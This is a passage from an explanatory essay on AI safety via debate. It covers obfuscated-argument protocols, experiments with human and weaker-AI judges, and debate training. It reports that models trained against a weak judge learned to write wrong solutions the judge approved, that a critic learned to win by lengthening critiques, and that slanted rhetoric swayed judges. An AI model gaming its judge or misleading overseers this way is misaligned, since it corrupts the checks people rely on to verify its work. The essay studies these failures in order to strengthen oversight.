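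Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that one part is false, gives each part a 75% chance of being true, and concludes that the argument fails. Alice picks a part at random and says that 75% is too low. If a human then checks that part, Alice gains 0.25 points if it is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from both herself and Bob no longer helps her.

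Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, can always give probabilities that she can't reliably fault. This holds only if she splits each claim into a few parts at a time, because the work his general strategy requires grows exponentially with the number of parts.

This protection can also make honest provers lose. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 100 steps, all of them essential. Bob can claim that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. If he were right, the argument would certainly fail, even though each step would have a 99% chance of being true. Whichever step Alice picks, she can only show that his estimate was off by one percentage point, which isn't enough for her to win.

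The honest prover is safe if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and she claims that most of them do. A critic would have to overturn 50 of the 200 to remove the majority. A 1% doubt about each study can therefore create at most a 4% doubt about her claim, compared with 100% for the chain of 100 steps.

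The protocol rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. It also requires that an honest Alice can answer every part of her argument correctly. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly in its main theorem, and a later version corrects this. I think the result only partly solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, because many honest arguments are long chains and may have no stable version.

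### Debates before human judges

Much of the early evidence for debate came from experiments, such as those by Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in which judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tried tasks where the judge could see everything, and on those tasks debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

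Advice from a single expert can make a judge less accurate than no advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy, in which a single expert advises the judge, lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among people who began with mainstream views.

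*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

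Even after the debate, these judges were individually only moderately more accurate than a coin toss. They did better when Carro and colleagues pooled their votes and gave more weight to confident ones. The pooled accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not detectably improve accuracy.

Judges can also be swayed by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that slanted rhetoric moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

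### Debates before weaker AI models

Developers may want AI judges, because human time is expensive. Carro and colleagues showed the same kind of debates to AI models weaker than the debaters, without giving them any false beliefs beforehand:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
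| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The only statistically significant changes were the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model. Gemma would have done far better if it had ignored the debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when debate helps such a judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some trials, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions.

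In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken and tended to report the critic's opinion as if it were evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit and that further rebuttals added nothing measurable.

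Training is a harder test, because a model that practises against the same judge many times can learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model approved its solutions. The trained model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so approvals kept rising while accuracy fell. They then added a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic. Training against the true answers reached 77.3%.

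The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer and longer, until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, much as a length limit removed the chatbots' advantage over human debaters. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge without such restrictions, although a short limit can also keep a critic from explaining a real error.

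None of these experiments offers a guarantee close to that of the ball test. The colour-blind woman can calculate a cheat's chance of success before she starts, whereas a debate's error rate depends on the judge, the topic and the debaters' skill. Researchers have to measure that rate on questions whose answers they already know, and it may be higher on the questions they need debate for.

### True claims that the prover chooses

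Soundness protects a checker only from false claims. The man who showed the mathematician theorems in a misleading order could have given her a valid proof of each one, and the seller of the faulty machine could have proved that the other 99 parts worked. In both cases, the checker would have verified every proof correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

An opponent can help here where a lone prover can't, because he can bring up the part the seller left out. But the opponent has to know about that part, and it has to bear on the question they are debating. If the seller chooses the question, he can ask whether those 99 parts are sound, and an honest opponent will have to agree that they are.

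Many claims also have no test that a dishonest prover would fail. Claire can't toss a coin to find out whether the recruiter has another candidate he would hire. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease because she has seen hundreds of cases, and a patient who accepted only what he could verify would have to ignore her diagnosis.
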